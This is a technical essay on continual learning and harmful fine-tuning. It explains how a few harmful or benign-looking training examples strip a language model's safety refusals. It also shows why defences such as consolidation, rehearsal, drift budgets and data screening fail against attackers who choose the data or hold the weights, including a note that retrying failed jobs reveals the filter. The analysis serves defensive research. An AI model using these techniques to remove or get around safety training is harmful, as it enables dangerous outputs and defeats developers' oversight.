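# Why methods against catastrophic forgetting assume benign task sequences and fail against adversarial fine-tuning

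## Forgetting, safety training and the three families of protective methods

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on an earlier task, caused by training a neural network on a later one. Researchers have studied it since the late 1980s. In continual learning, the field that grew up around this problem, they train one model on a sequence of tasks while trying to preserve its performance on the earlier ones. For most of that time the earlier task was something like recognising handwritten digits or playing an Atari game, but more recently it has also been refusing dangerous requests. Companies train language models to refuse, customers then train those models further on their own data, and the refusals weaken or disappear. This closely resembles forgetting, so researchers tried the existing methods against it. Whether those methods protect a model depends on who chose the later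 task and why.

### Two tasks and one set of weights

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the best-known demonstration. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the seventeen addition facts that involve a one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it answered them all correctly. Then they trained it on the seventeen facts that involve a two. Within five rounds of the new training, accuracy on the first set had fallen from 100% to 20%. After ten rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth it was zero. People who learn a second list of word pairs after a first also forget some of the first, but more gradually.

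Forgetting happens because a network stores everything it learns in one shared set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are on the training data. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one per parameter, and it gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each training step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. When the data contain only twos, the loss doesn't measure errors on ones, so training changes the weights to fit the twos regardless of the effect on ones. Early connectionists knew this would do some harm. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks, but they don't.

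In the textbook case, the same network learns both tasks if the trainer mixes them together, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting. Some setting of the weights serves both tasks, but training on one task after the other does not find it. French also reports that a network that fails every old question can sometimes relearn the old material very quickly, so a score of zero does not prove that everything is gone.

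A model that stops learning can avoid forgetting, but it gives up plasticity, the capacity to learn something new, to keep its stability, the capacity to retain what it has learned. In the stability-plasticity trade-off, more of one tends to mean less of the other. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, place catastrophic forgetting at one end of a continuum and "entrenchment", where early learning nearly blocks later learning, at the other. *Comparison of Input-Data Matrix Representations Used for Continual Learning* sets out a common way to measure both capacities. Forgetting is the model's best score on an old task minus its current score, averaged over all old tasks, and stability is one minus forgetting. The plasticity measure combines the model's score on the new task with the number of passes through the data it needs to reach that score. McCloskey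 and Cohen's network had adequate plasticity but ended with a forgetting of 1 and a stability of 0.

Evaluations have to report performance on the old and new tasks separately. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a model scoring 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one scoring 100% and 0%. New-task performance matters even when the goal is to preserve safety training, because nobody will buy a language model that keeps its refusals but can't learn the customer's task.

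### Training a model to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, some of which describes how to do harmful things. At that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency afterwards through instruction tuning (further training on requests paired with good answers) and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers supply the reward. For example, *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests, each paired with a detailed refusal, and half were harmless requests that merely sound harmful, included to keep the model from refusing too much. The protected behaviour is the refusal of harmful requests that this training produces, which has to survive any later training.

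In 2023 it became clear how little further training it takes to undo safety training. Meta had published the weights of its Llama 2 models, and OpenAI had begun letting customers upload data to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, that is, to train it further on a smaller and more specific dataset. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models from both companies. They wrote a test of 330 harmful instructions based on the companies' own lists of prohibited uses, had GPT-4 grade each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and measured the share that scored 5.

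| Model | Data for fine-tuning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 0.3% | 16.1% |

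The ten-example run cost less than 20 cents on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps on Llama 2. The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had become generally compliant, beyond the ten requests they were trained on. Ten other examples contained nothing harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them, but training on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. Such further training, on data chosen wholly or partly to remove the protected behaviour, is called harmful fine-tuning.

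The bottom half of the table covers Alpaca and Dolly, general-purpose collections of instructions and answers that were not designed to cause harm. One pass of training on them still damaged safety, though clearly less than the harmful examples did. Qi and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, so some of it comes from the training settings and not from the content of the data.

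The effect still appears in newer models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 randomly drawn Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests it answers instead of refusing, from 6.2% to 75.4%. That is a far larger jump than Qi and colleagues saw with the whole of Alpaca, but the comparison needs care because the two groups used different judges, models and settings. The 100-example run also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from about 69% to 55%, a much smaller loss than the loss of refusal.

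Guo and colleagues then repeated the run with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to them. The correction is built from thin matrices, so it can change the model in relatively few directions. With LoRA, the attack success rate was 2.4% after 100 examples, lower than before any fine-tuning, but 44.8% after 5,000. Restricting the update delayed the rise in attack success, at least with the harmless data and mid-sized model they tested.

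It is less clear why harmless data does this. Qi and colleagues suggested that the cause might be catastrophic forgetting or a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless. Researchers still disagree about whether lost safety is ordinary forgetting, partly because Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, restored a broken model's refusals to about 99% with ten examples.

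### Safety as task 1

Whatever the mechanism, the situation has the shape of a continual-learning problem with two tasks, and Alssum and colleagues write it down that way. Safety training is task 1, with data D_safe. The user's data, D_user, are task 2. The developer starts from a pretrained model with parameters θ_0 and trains it on D_safe, which gives the safe parameters θ_safe. Fine-tuning on D_user then moves the parameters from θ_safe to some new point, θ_ft. Write L_safe(θ) for the loss on the safety data at parameters θ, and L_user(θ) for the loss on the user's data. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces L_user and pays no attention to L_safe. The quantity of interest is the rise in the safety loss:

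L_safe(θ_ft) − L_safe(θ_safe)

A protective method is meant to keep this difference near zero (stability) while still allowing L_user to decrease (plasticity).

How fast L_safe rises as the parameters move away from θ_safe depends on the direction of the move. If safety training has reached a local minimum, the gradient of L_safe at θ_safe is close to zero, so the effect of a small move depends mainly on the curvature of the loss. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature by giving the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in each direction. The user's data can push the model some distance along a flat direction with almost no loss of safety, but even a short move along a sharply curved direction may severely damage safety.

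Theorems about forgetting usually concern losses like L_safe, while experiments on language models mostly report attack success rates. The two are related, but a bound on the first does not automatically bound the second, because L_safe is an average over the examples in D_safe and an attack success rate is measured on requests that need not resemble them. Researchers must also choose when to measure safety. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, require the parameters to stay inside a safe region at every step of training, which is stricter than requiring them to end up there, though only the final parameters matter to someone who uses just the finished model.

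### Consolidation, projection and rehearsal

Methods against forgetting come in many varieties, but three ideas account for most of what people have tried on safety training.

Consolidation penalises changes to the parameters that mattered for the earlier task. The standard version is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, modelled on the way brains seem to make important synapses less changeable. They describe the penalty as a spring that ties each parameter to its old value, with stiffer springs on the parameters that task 1 relied on. When they made all the springs equally stiff, the network retained much of the old task but could not properly learn the new one. The method assumes that a large network has very many parameter settings that perform equally well, so a good solution for task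 2 probably lies close to the solution for task 1. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same title, found much less forgetting than with plain training, but slightly worse learning of new tasks.

Projection methods change the update rather than the loss. Before each update, they identify the directions in parameter space that are important for the earlier task, remove the part of the update that lies along them, and apply the rest. Methods differ in how they find these directions. Some keep a few examples from task 1 and use them to compute the gradient of the old loss, while others estimate how much each parameter mattered. Some remove the conflicting part only when the new update would increase the old loss.

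In rehearsal, the trainer stores some examples from task 1 and mixes them with the data of task 2, which approximates the mixed training under which networks don't forget. Another version stores the old model's outputs on those examples and trains the new model to reproduce them. Van de Ven and colleagues call rehearsal perhaps the most widely used approach, and they note that a fairly small store can be enough because keeping a skill is usually less demanding than acquiring it. The trainer must then choose which examples to keep. For safety training, the store would hold harmful requests and their refusals, and these would have to represent every harmful request it leaves out.

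### Tasks that arrive and tasks that are aimed

All three ideas work in the settings researchers developed them for, and Alssum and colleagues found in 2025 that versions of all three also reduced the loss of refusals in a language model. In one of those settings, Kirkpatrick and colleagues made a sequence of digit tasks by shuffling the pixels of every image, with a new random shuffle for each task. For their second experiment, they drew ten Atari games at random from those a standard agent plays well, and randomised the order. The other usual ways to build a sequence, according to van de Ven and colleagues, are to split a dataset by class, rotate the images, add noise, or alternate between datasets. Some of these sequences are hard, but the next task never depends on where the method is weak. A random shuffle of pixels may disturb the weights that matter most for the previous task, but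 only by chance.

Qi and colleagues describe an attacker who designs training examples to remove a model's refusals, and they warn that such a person might also search for datasets that look entirely harmless but do the most damage. Alssum and colleagues observe that once the user's data contains harmful examples, the model faces more than forgetting, because the new examples conflict with what it learned before. Good results on random task sequences show how a method performs on a typical task, but an attacker looks for an atypical one and can try again after a failure.

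None of this shows that the methods fail against hostile data. A consolidation penalty or a store of old refusals may withstand a given attack even if the theory doesn't guarantee it. The claim to be tested is that researchers designed consolidation, projection and rehearsal without accounting for an attacker who chooses the tasks. Testing it requires examining what the theory guarantees and how far experiments can provide evidence where there is no guarantee.

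## Settling who chooses the data and who runs the training

Whether a protective method has any effect depends on who chooses the data for the later training and who runs the optimizer, the program that uses gradients to update the parameters. Consolidation, projection and rehearsal all work by changing what the optimizer does. A defender who runs the training can apply them, but if someone else runs it, they take effect only if that person includes them.

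The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts attackers by access in a similar way. Some can only slip examples into the training data, some can upload data to a service and see the outputs, and some can read and edit the parameters directly. For continual learning methods, most situations involve an honest customer of a fine-tuning service, a hostile customer, or someone who holds the weights.

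### An honest customer

Alssum and colleagues assume hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies the data and the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. The provider sets the loss, the learning rate and the number of steps, so it can add a penalty, project each gradient or mix in stored refusals, and the customer can't switch any of this off. An honest customer wants a model that is good at, say, maths problems, and any damage to its refusals is accidental.

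The provider also has defences outside the training step. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two for GPT-4 and GPT-4o models. Before training, Microsoft scans the customer's data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and the job fails if the scan finds content above a set severity. After training, an automated test runs simulated conversations with the new model, and Microsoft won't deploy a model that gives harmful answers too often. This test can detect forgetting, although neither check prevents it. Customers can't change the thresholds.

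### A hostile customer

The provider can still use all of these defences when the customer is hostile, because it still runs the training. It often can't tell whether a customer is hostile. *Antibody* (2026), which proposes a defence for fine-tuning services, assumes a dataset that mixes ordinary and harmful examples, and the customer may have included the harmful ones by accident.

A provider can run the training and still not control everything a defence depends on. One method that Alssum and colleagues tested, Learning without Forgetting, penalises changes in the model's internal state relative to the safe model. It stores no safety data, so it measures those changes on the customer's own examples, which lets a hostile customer choose the inputs on which the method limits change. When Alssum and colleagues used this method on Llama 2, the attack success rate was 2.8% after training on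 clean maths problems and 55.6% when a fifth of the examples were harmful. With Dark Experience Replay, a form of rehearsal that uses refusals the provider has stored, the rate rose only from 0.5% to 3.5%. The two methods differ in other ways too, and Alssum and colleagues attribute the failure of Learning without Forgetting to how far the harmful data lie from what the safe model learned. Still, the comparison is a good reason to check who supplies the data a hosted defence uses.

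A hostile customer can also try again. Microsoft tells customers which categories of harm made a job fail, and it doesn't charge for the failed job. This helps honest customers repair their datasets, but it also gives hostile customers information about the filter. Screening the data is a weak defence by itself, because examples that look harmless can still break a model's refusals, as happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo. A test of the finished model doesn't depend on how the data look, but it covers only the kinds of request that the provider thought to include.

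OpenAI is phasing out self-serve hosted fine-tuning. It closed the platform to new customers on May 7, 2026, and the remaining active customers will no longer be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

### Someone who holds the weights

Anyone can download open weights and train them in any way. The defender acts once, before release, and has no part in what follows. An attacker doesn't need to defeat a consolidation penalty, because ordinary fine-tuning code doesn't contain one. The same goes for a projection step or a replay buffer. Only the released parameters can still resist, if the defender has found a starting point from which harmful training is slow or ruins the model. (An honest user could add the penalty voluntarily, given the safety data or importance estimates it needs.)

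Some defences lose one of their two stages when a model's weights are released. *Antibody* combines a special form of safety training with a second stage that reweights the customer's examples during fine-tuning. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, leave out the second stage when they classify it as a defence for open weights, because that stage needs a provider who controls the fine-tuning. They applied six other defences to four models and trained each defended model for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, at three learning rates. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, although one defence kept one model's harmfulness low throughout. The attack was continued training, not tailored to any of the defences.

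People who hold a model's weights may or may not be hostile. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish a "safety regime", in which slowing harmful training helps to prevent accidental misuse, from a "security regime" with motivated attackers. Their method provably slows training in the safety regime. In the security regime, they prove that an attacker who knows enough can undo this method and a broad class of similar ones, though doing so increases the model's size linearly.

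Calling a model "hosted" or "open" doesn't always establish who runs the optimizer. With Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a training service for open-weight models, the customer writes the loss function and the training loop, the company's machines run them, and the customer can download the result. Tinker restricts training to low-rank adapters, but the customer can still omit a penalty from the loss, so it counts as open-weight access here. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), by contrast, studies a case where the publisher releases most of the parameters but keeps a small safety-critical set frozen or encrypted, while the attacker controls the data, the optimizer and the rest of the pipeline. Part of that defence survives release as long as those parameters stay locked.

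### From an average to a maximum

The three cases call for different guarantees. Let A stand for a training procedure, meaning everything except the data: the loss, the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of steps. Let D be a dataset. Forgetting is then the rise in the safety loss after procedure A has trained the safe model on D:

Δ(D, A) = L_safe(A(θ_safe, D)) − L_safe(θ_safe)

| | Benign guarantee | Adversarial guarantee |
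|---|---|---|
| Formula | E[Δ(D, A₀)] ≤ ε, with D drawn from P | max Δ(D, A) ≤ ε, over all D and A with cost(D, A) ≤ B |
| In words | With the provider's procedure A₀, forgetting is at most ε on average over the datasets that customers tend to bring. | Forgetting is at most ε for every dataset and every procedure that the attacker can afford. |

P is the distribution of customers' tasks, and B is the attacker budget, meaning the compute, data and optimization steps a hostile fine-tuner can use. The benign guarantee covers an honest customer, while the adversarial guarantee, as written, covers an attacker who holds the weights. A hostile customer of a hosted service can choose only the dataset, because the training procedure stays fixed at A₀. The maximum is then taken over datasets alone, which makes the guarantee weaker and may make it much easier to meet.

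What changes between the two columns is "on average" to "for every". The benign guarantee can hold even though some dataset destroys the refusals completely, provided that hardly anyone brings it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider's customers bring one of three tasks:

| Task | Customers who bring it | Rise in attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 900 in 1,000 | 0.5 points |
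| Customer-service chats | 99 in 1,000 | 2 points |
| Data aimed at the refusals | 1 in 1,000 | 85 points |

The average rise is about 0.7 points, which few providers would worry about, but the maximum is 85. If forgetting is never negative, an average of 0.7 means that fewer than one customer in a hundred can bring a task that causes an 85-point rise. A hostile customer, however, doesn't pick a task at random from P and will bring the third task every time.

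Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, make the same point about faults in general. A fault might occur by accident one time in a million, but an attacker who controls what triggers it can cause it every time. They therefore recommend estimating probabilities for accidents, modelling the worst case for attackers, and judging a safeguard separately against each. By that standard, a method whose guarantee covers only benign data is still useful for honest customers.

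The phrase "worst-case" in a theorem about forgetting does not make the theorem adversarial. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, fit a linear model to one task after another. They define forgetting after k tasks as the average squared error on the tasks seen so far:

F(k) = (1/k) Σ_t ‖X_t w_k − y_t‖²

Here X_t and y_t are the inputs and correct answers of the task at step t, and w_k is the model after step k. Worst-case forgetting is the largest value of F(k) over all task collections with bounded data and joint realizability, meaning that one parameter setting of bounded size solves all the tasks. This excludes a customer who trains the model to answer the same requests that the safety data train it to refuse. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) uses "worst-case expected forgetting", which takes the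 worst collection of tasks but averages over a random order.

*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) makes the benign assumption that tasks are ordered randomly, and bounds expected forgetting after k tasks by 10R²‖x*‖²/k, where R limits the size of the data and x* is a solution that all the tasks share. The bound is reassuring for long sequences, but for fewer than ten tasks it exceeds R²‖x*‖², the largest possible loss for a model with every parameter at zero. Safety training followed by one customer's fine-tuning job falls in this range, since it is a sequence of only two tasks.

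Researchers also use averages when building defences against attackers. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) want a model to withstand strong attacks of, for example, 500 training steps, including attacks not used in its training. But they minimise an average over attacks sampled from a training set. They tested the result against up to 26 attacks. OpenAI looked for the maximum damage more directly in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) by maliciously fine-tuning its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, with the training system it uses for its reasoning models. In both cases, the worst damage found is a lower limit on the maximum, since an untested attack may do more.

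### Who enforces a drift budget

Many guarantees hold only within a drift budget, a limit on how far something may move in total. Researchers use the term in two senses.

*STABLE* (Li, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) trains on the new task while keeping the parameters θ within a budget τ of θ_old, the solution to the earlier tasks, so that ‖θ − θ_old‖ ≤ τ. The optimizer pulls the parameters back towards θ_old, increasing the pull when the distance exceeds τ and reducing it when the distance falls below τ, so the parameters can exceed the limit for a while. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) instead limits the change in the model's outputs on a reference set of inputs. For small parameter changes, this amounts to measuring distance with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how fast the output distribution changes as the parameters move slightly in each direction.

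Whoever runs the optimizer enforces this kind of budget. The provider does so for both kinds of hosted customer, but nobody does for open weights. Even when the provider enforces the budget, the customer's data still influence the direction in which the model's parameters move. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) finds that the available directions can qualitatively change the outcome of fine-tuning under a fixed budget. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) followed Qwen3-8B through training on 5,000 ordinary instructions and found that the model tolerated moderate drift in dangerous directions, then lost its safety sharply once the drift had built up. A provider would have to set the budget for the most dangerous direction, which may leave little room for an honest customer's model to learn.

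In the other sense, a budget limits how far the tasks move. *Retrieval-Augmented Memory for Online Learning* (2025) adds up the distances between successive data distributions, V_T = Σ dist(P_t, P_{t−1}), and assumes that the total stays moderate. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) similarly adds up changes in the rewards and transitions of web agents' environment. This kind of budget is an assumption about the world that nobody enforces. It is often fair when nobody is choosing the tasks to do harm, but a hostile customer decides how far the next task lies from the last. *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* (Shah, Arya and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that, in its setting, it may be impossible to keep forgetting within a small tolerance if losses change arbitrarily between tasks.

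A standard distance between datasets would not help a provider enforce the second kind of budget by rejecting datasets too far from its safety data. Total variation distance, which *Retrieval-Augmented Memory for Online Learning* gives as an example, ranges from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when two datasets have no examples in common. A set of maths problems and a set of harmful requests with full answers would both be at distance 1, because neither shares a request-and-answer pair with the safety data. The provider would therefore have to accept both datasets or reject both.

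## Checking what the forgetting theorems assume about the order of tasks

Most theorems that quantify forgetting are about linear regression, because its training can be analyzed exactly. Evron and colleagues prove that the order of tasks can determine how much a model forgets, even when the model and training method stay the same. Forgetting shrinks towards zero as training goes on if the tasks repeat in a cycle or come up at random, but it can approach its maximum if each task comes only once, in an order somebody has chosen. Safety training followed by fine-tuning on a stranger's data is an example of the second case.

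### Training as projection

Their running example is a company training a pedestrian detector for a self-driving car. The company can drive the car in only one country at a time. It trains the detector in one country until it works well, then ships the car to the next, hoping to end up with a detector that works in all of them.

In the theory, the detector is a linear model, which multiplies each of d input features by a weight and adds the results. The inputs of task m form a matrix X_m. The model is overparameterized, meaning that each task has fewer independent examples than the model has weights (the rank of X_m is below d). Infinitely many weight settings then fit the task perfectly. They form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, called the task's solution space.

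Evron and colleagues train a linear model on each task until the error on that task is zero. For a linear model, gradient descent always ends at the point in the task's solution space nearest to where it started, so training on a task amounts to projecting the current weights onto that space. They store no old data and use no method to prevent forgetting.

The assumption of bounded data means that no matrix X_m stretches a vector (its singular values are at most 1). Joint realizability puts a shared solution w*, of length at most 1, in every solution space. Training on the task at step t then has a simple form:

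w_t − w* = P_t (w_{t−1} − w*)

P_t is the projection that keeps only the directions task t leaves undetermined. A projection never lengthens a vector, so the model never gets farther from w*. It starts at zero, at most 1 away from w*, so F(k), the average error on past tasks, stays between 0 and 1. Evron and colleagues call forgetting catastrophic for a given order if worst-case forgetting does not go to zero as k grows.

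### Many small turns

A model that never moves away from w* can still forget, because it may approach w* extremely slowly. Suppose that, in two dimensions, every solution space is a line through w* and the model starts on the first line at a distance of 1 from w*. Training on a second task moves the model to the nearest point on the second line. If the two lines meet at an angle φ, the model's distance from w* is multiplied by cos φ. When the singular values equal 1, the error on the first task is the squared distance from the model to the first line.

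A single turn leaves an error of at most 0.25 on the first task, which occurs at 45°. A turn of 90° puts the model exactly on w*. A series of small turns can leave a much larger error, because the cosine of a small angle is almost 1, so each turn brings the model hardly any closer to w*, while the angles add up. After ten turns of 9°, the model is on a line at right angles to the first, with an error of 0.78 on the first task. With 25 turns of 3.6°, the error is 0.91.

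Evron and colleagues need more tasks than this because they measure forgetting as an average over all tasks seen. In their construction, consecutive tasks are similar, which keeps the model far from w*. Most tasks also lie close to the first one and almost at right angles to the last, so the final model has a large error on nearly all of them. Pushing forgetting above 90% takes 7,201 tasks, of which 7,081 fall within the first 7.4° and the other 120 cover the remaining 82.6°. With k tasks, forgetting is at least about 1 − √(72/(k−1)), which approaches the maximum of 1 at a rate of 1/√k.

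A hostile fine-tuner cares about the safety task alone, not that average, and 25 later tasks are enough to ruin the model's performance on it. If the safety data and the attacker's data share a solution, one later task cannot raise the error on the safety task above 0.25, so the attacker needs more than one. Someone who holds the weights can train on as many tasks in a row as they like. A hosted customer can do the same if the provider accepts further jobs on a model the customer has already tuned.

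Such a sequence is also hard to detect from the model's error on incoming tasks. In the 25-turn example, the error on each new task is below 0.004 before the model trains on it. Evron and colleagues point out that in their construction this error, which learning theorists call regret, goes to zero while forgetting goes to 1. A provider who rejected only datasets on which the current model had high error would accept every dataset in the sequence.

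### Orders that bring the tasks back

In a cyclic order, T tasks repeat in a fixed rotation. For three or more tasks and more than T rounds, Evron and colleagues prove that worst-case forgetting after k steps is at most T²/√k. With three tasks and 900 steps, the bound is 9/30, or 0.3. The steps of their proof give a bound of 0.2 for the first task in the rotation alone. Their second bound is T²(d − r_max)/(2k), where r_max is the highest rank of any task. It is tighter when each task leaves few directions undetermined.

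The true worst case may be much lower than 0.3, since their lower bound for the same numbers is only 0.00015. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* lists a later upper bound by Kong and colleagues of T³/k, which gives about 0.03, ignoring a constant factor.

The proof relies on tasks repeating. At the end of any round, the error on the m-th task is at most m times the amount by which the model's squared distance to w* will fall in the next round. That squared distance starts at 1 or less and never rises, so the falls cannot add up to more than 1, and the model cannot keep making large errors round after round. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that the errors are small at the last step, not just on average. The proof doesn't cover a task that never returns, because an error on it need not bring the model closer to w* later.

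In the random order, each step draws one of the T tasks with equal probability, and tasks can repeat. Expected forgetting after k steps is then at most 9(d − r_avg)/k, where d is the number of weights and r_avg is the average rank of the tasks. This bound does not depend on the number of tasks. After 900 steps, it is 0.1 if the average task leaves 10 directions undetermined, but 1 if it leaves 100, which is uninformative. Fine-tuning data leave almost all the directions of an 8-billion-parameter model undetermined, so if the formula applied to such a model, the bound would be uninformative for roughly the first 70 billion steps.

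| Order | Does a task come back? | Worst-case forgetting after k steps | With k = 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, each task once | Never | At least about 1 − √(72/(k−1)) | At least about 0.7 |
| Cyclic, three tasks | Every third step | At most 9/√k | At most 0.3 |
| Cyclic, two tasks | Every second step | About 1/(2e(k−1)) | About 0.0002 |
| Random, with repeats | By chance | At most 9(d − r_avg)/k, in expectation | At most 0.1 if d − r_avg = 10 |

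Safety training normally happens once, before release, and whoever fine-tunes the model afterwards has no reason to repeat it. This case falls in the first row of the table. A provider of hosted fine-tuning could move it to the third row by alternating between the safety data and the customer's data. In the linear model, worst-case forgetting is 0.125 after one round of this and below 0.01 after ten, even though every round ends with the customer's task. With open weights, only the person fine-tuning the model could repeat the safety training.

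### Random and greedy orders

The 2022 results do not separate the effect of repetition from that of randomness, because the random order also repeats tasks. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* separates them by shuffling the tasks and training on each one once. Expected forgetting still goes to zero, so repetition is not necessary when the order is random. The expected forgetting is at most the smaller of 7/⁴√(k−1) and (d − r_avg + 1)/(k−1), times a factor for the scale of the problem.

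The proof shows that training on a whole task to convergence is equivalent to a single step of stochastic gradient descent on a modified loss. Each step of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, uses a randomly drawn piece of the data, and much of the method's theory relies on that randomness. A bound obtained through this equivalence therefore depends on the tasks being drawn at random.

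The fourth-root bound does not depend on the number of weights, but it is weak, falling below the largest possible forgetting only after about 38,000 tasks. Later work quickly improved on it. For k = 900 tasks, a bound of 13/√k by Attia and colleagues gives 0.43, and the 10/k bound from *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* gives about 0.01.

For honest customers, who don't coordinate with one another, this result is reassuring about the average task but less so about refusals. Safety training always comes first, whereas these theorems average over orders in which any task may come first. They also average over tasks. If average forgetting over 900 tasks is 0.01, the total error is 9, and the safety task could account for 1 of that, which would mean it was completely forgotten. A bound on the average would have to be below 1/900 to rule this out.

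The same result casts doubt on some of the experimental evidence for protective methods. Many benchmarks, including the shuffled-pixel digits on which Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation, use a random task order. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* warns that this may distort their results, since random order alone reduces forgetting over a long sequence. It cites an experiment by Lesort and colleagues in which each task used a random subset of the classes, and plain training forgot less as the sequence went on. Real tasks often change gradually, and the construction with many small turns is an extreme case of this.

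*Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a trainer who chooses the task order greedily, always picking the remaining task whose solution space lies farthest from the current weights. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance to w* falls by the square of the step, so the longest step brings the weights closest to w*. The greedy rule beat random order on 50 synthetic regression tasks and on 50 two-way image classification tasks, which used a linear model trained on top of a fixed network.

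Tsipory and colleagues then built a collection of tasks that defeats the rule. For any d of at least 30, it contains d − 1 tasks with a common solution, and the average error after one pass is at least 1/8 − 1/(4d). With 999 tasks in 1,000 dimensions, that bound is about 0.125, and longer sequences don't reduce it. The order was meant to help, but whoever designs the tasks can predict which one the rule will pick next. An adaptive adversary, who knows the defence and chooses the data in response, is in the same position. If the rule may repeat tasks, the failure goes away and the error falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the cube root of k. They also propose a hybrid that starts greedily and switches to a random order once the steps become short, which inherits the guarantees for random orders.

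### What any learner has to remember

These results cover only plain training. A more sophisticated learning algorithm might handle tasks in any order, and two papers analyze what it would need to do so.

*Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) considers, for each task, the set of all parameter settings that count as remembering it. A learner that never forgets must always choose parameters in the overlap of the sets so far, whichever task comes next. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, such a learner needs perfect memory, meaning that it must be able to reconstruct at least one example of every type of solution that the tasks so far have not ruled out. This is because future tasks may eliminate all types but one, and a learner that has discarded that one cannot recover it.

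They also prove that finding a point in the overlap is NP-hard when the sets can be arbitrary polytopes (shapes with flat sides), which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. This result is harder to interpret, because the problem they use as an illustration is easy for a learner that has kept all the training examples. In that problem, a linear model must get every answer right to within a tolerance, so each training example contributes two linear inequalities, and linear programming can find a common solution in polynomial time. The difficulty must therefore depend on how the learner represents the sets.

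Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, measure memory in bits. Their learner sees k + 1 tasks in sequence, may draw as many examples from each as it likes, and must end with an error of at most ε on every one. A single rule can solve all the tasks, so joint realizability holds. If d is the complexity of the family of possible rules (its VC dimension) and b is the number of bits in one data point, writing down a rule takes roughly db bits. For some families, any learner that goes through the tasks once needs memory of order kdb/ε, and saves no memory by using one device for the whole sequence instead of a separate device for each task.

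The proof uses a final task that the learner cannot anticipate. The data fall into k blocks, one for each of the first k tasks, and every example in those tasks has the answer "yes", so a learner that always answers "yes" makes no mistakes on them. The last task then presents examples from one of the blocks, all with the answer "no". The learner now has to separate these from the examples it saw earlier in that block, and because it didn't know which block would come up, it had to remember the details of all of them. In the proof the block is random, so the result doesn't require an adversary who picks a block the learner remembers poorly.

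Revisiting the tasks also reduces the memory needed here. With c passes over the sequence, the algorithm by Chen and colleagues needs memory of order (k/ε)^(2/c) · db, ignoring logarithmic factors. For k = 100 tasks and an error of ε = 1%, one pass takes about 10,000 times the memory of a single rule, and eight passes take about 10 times.

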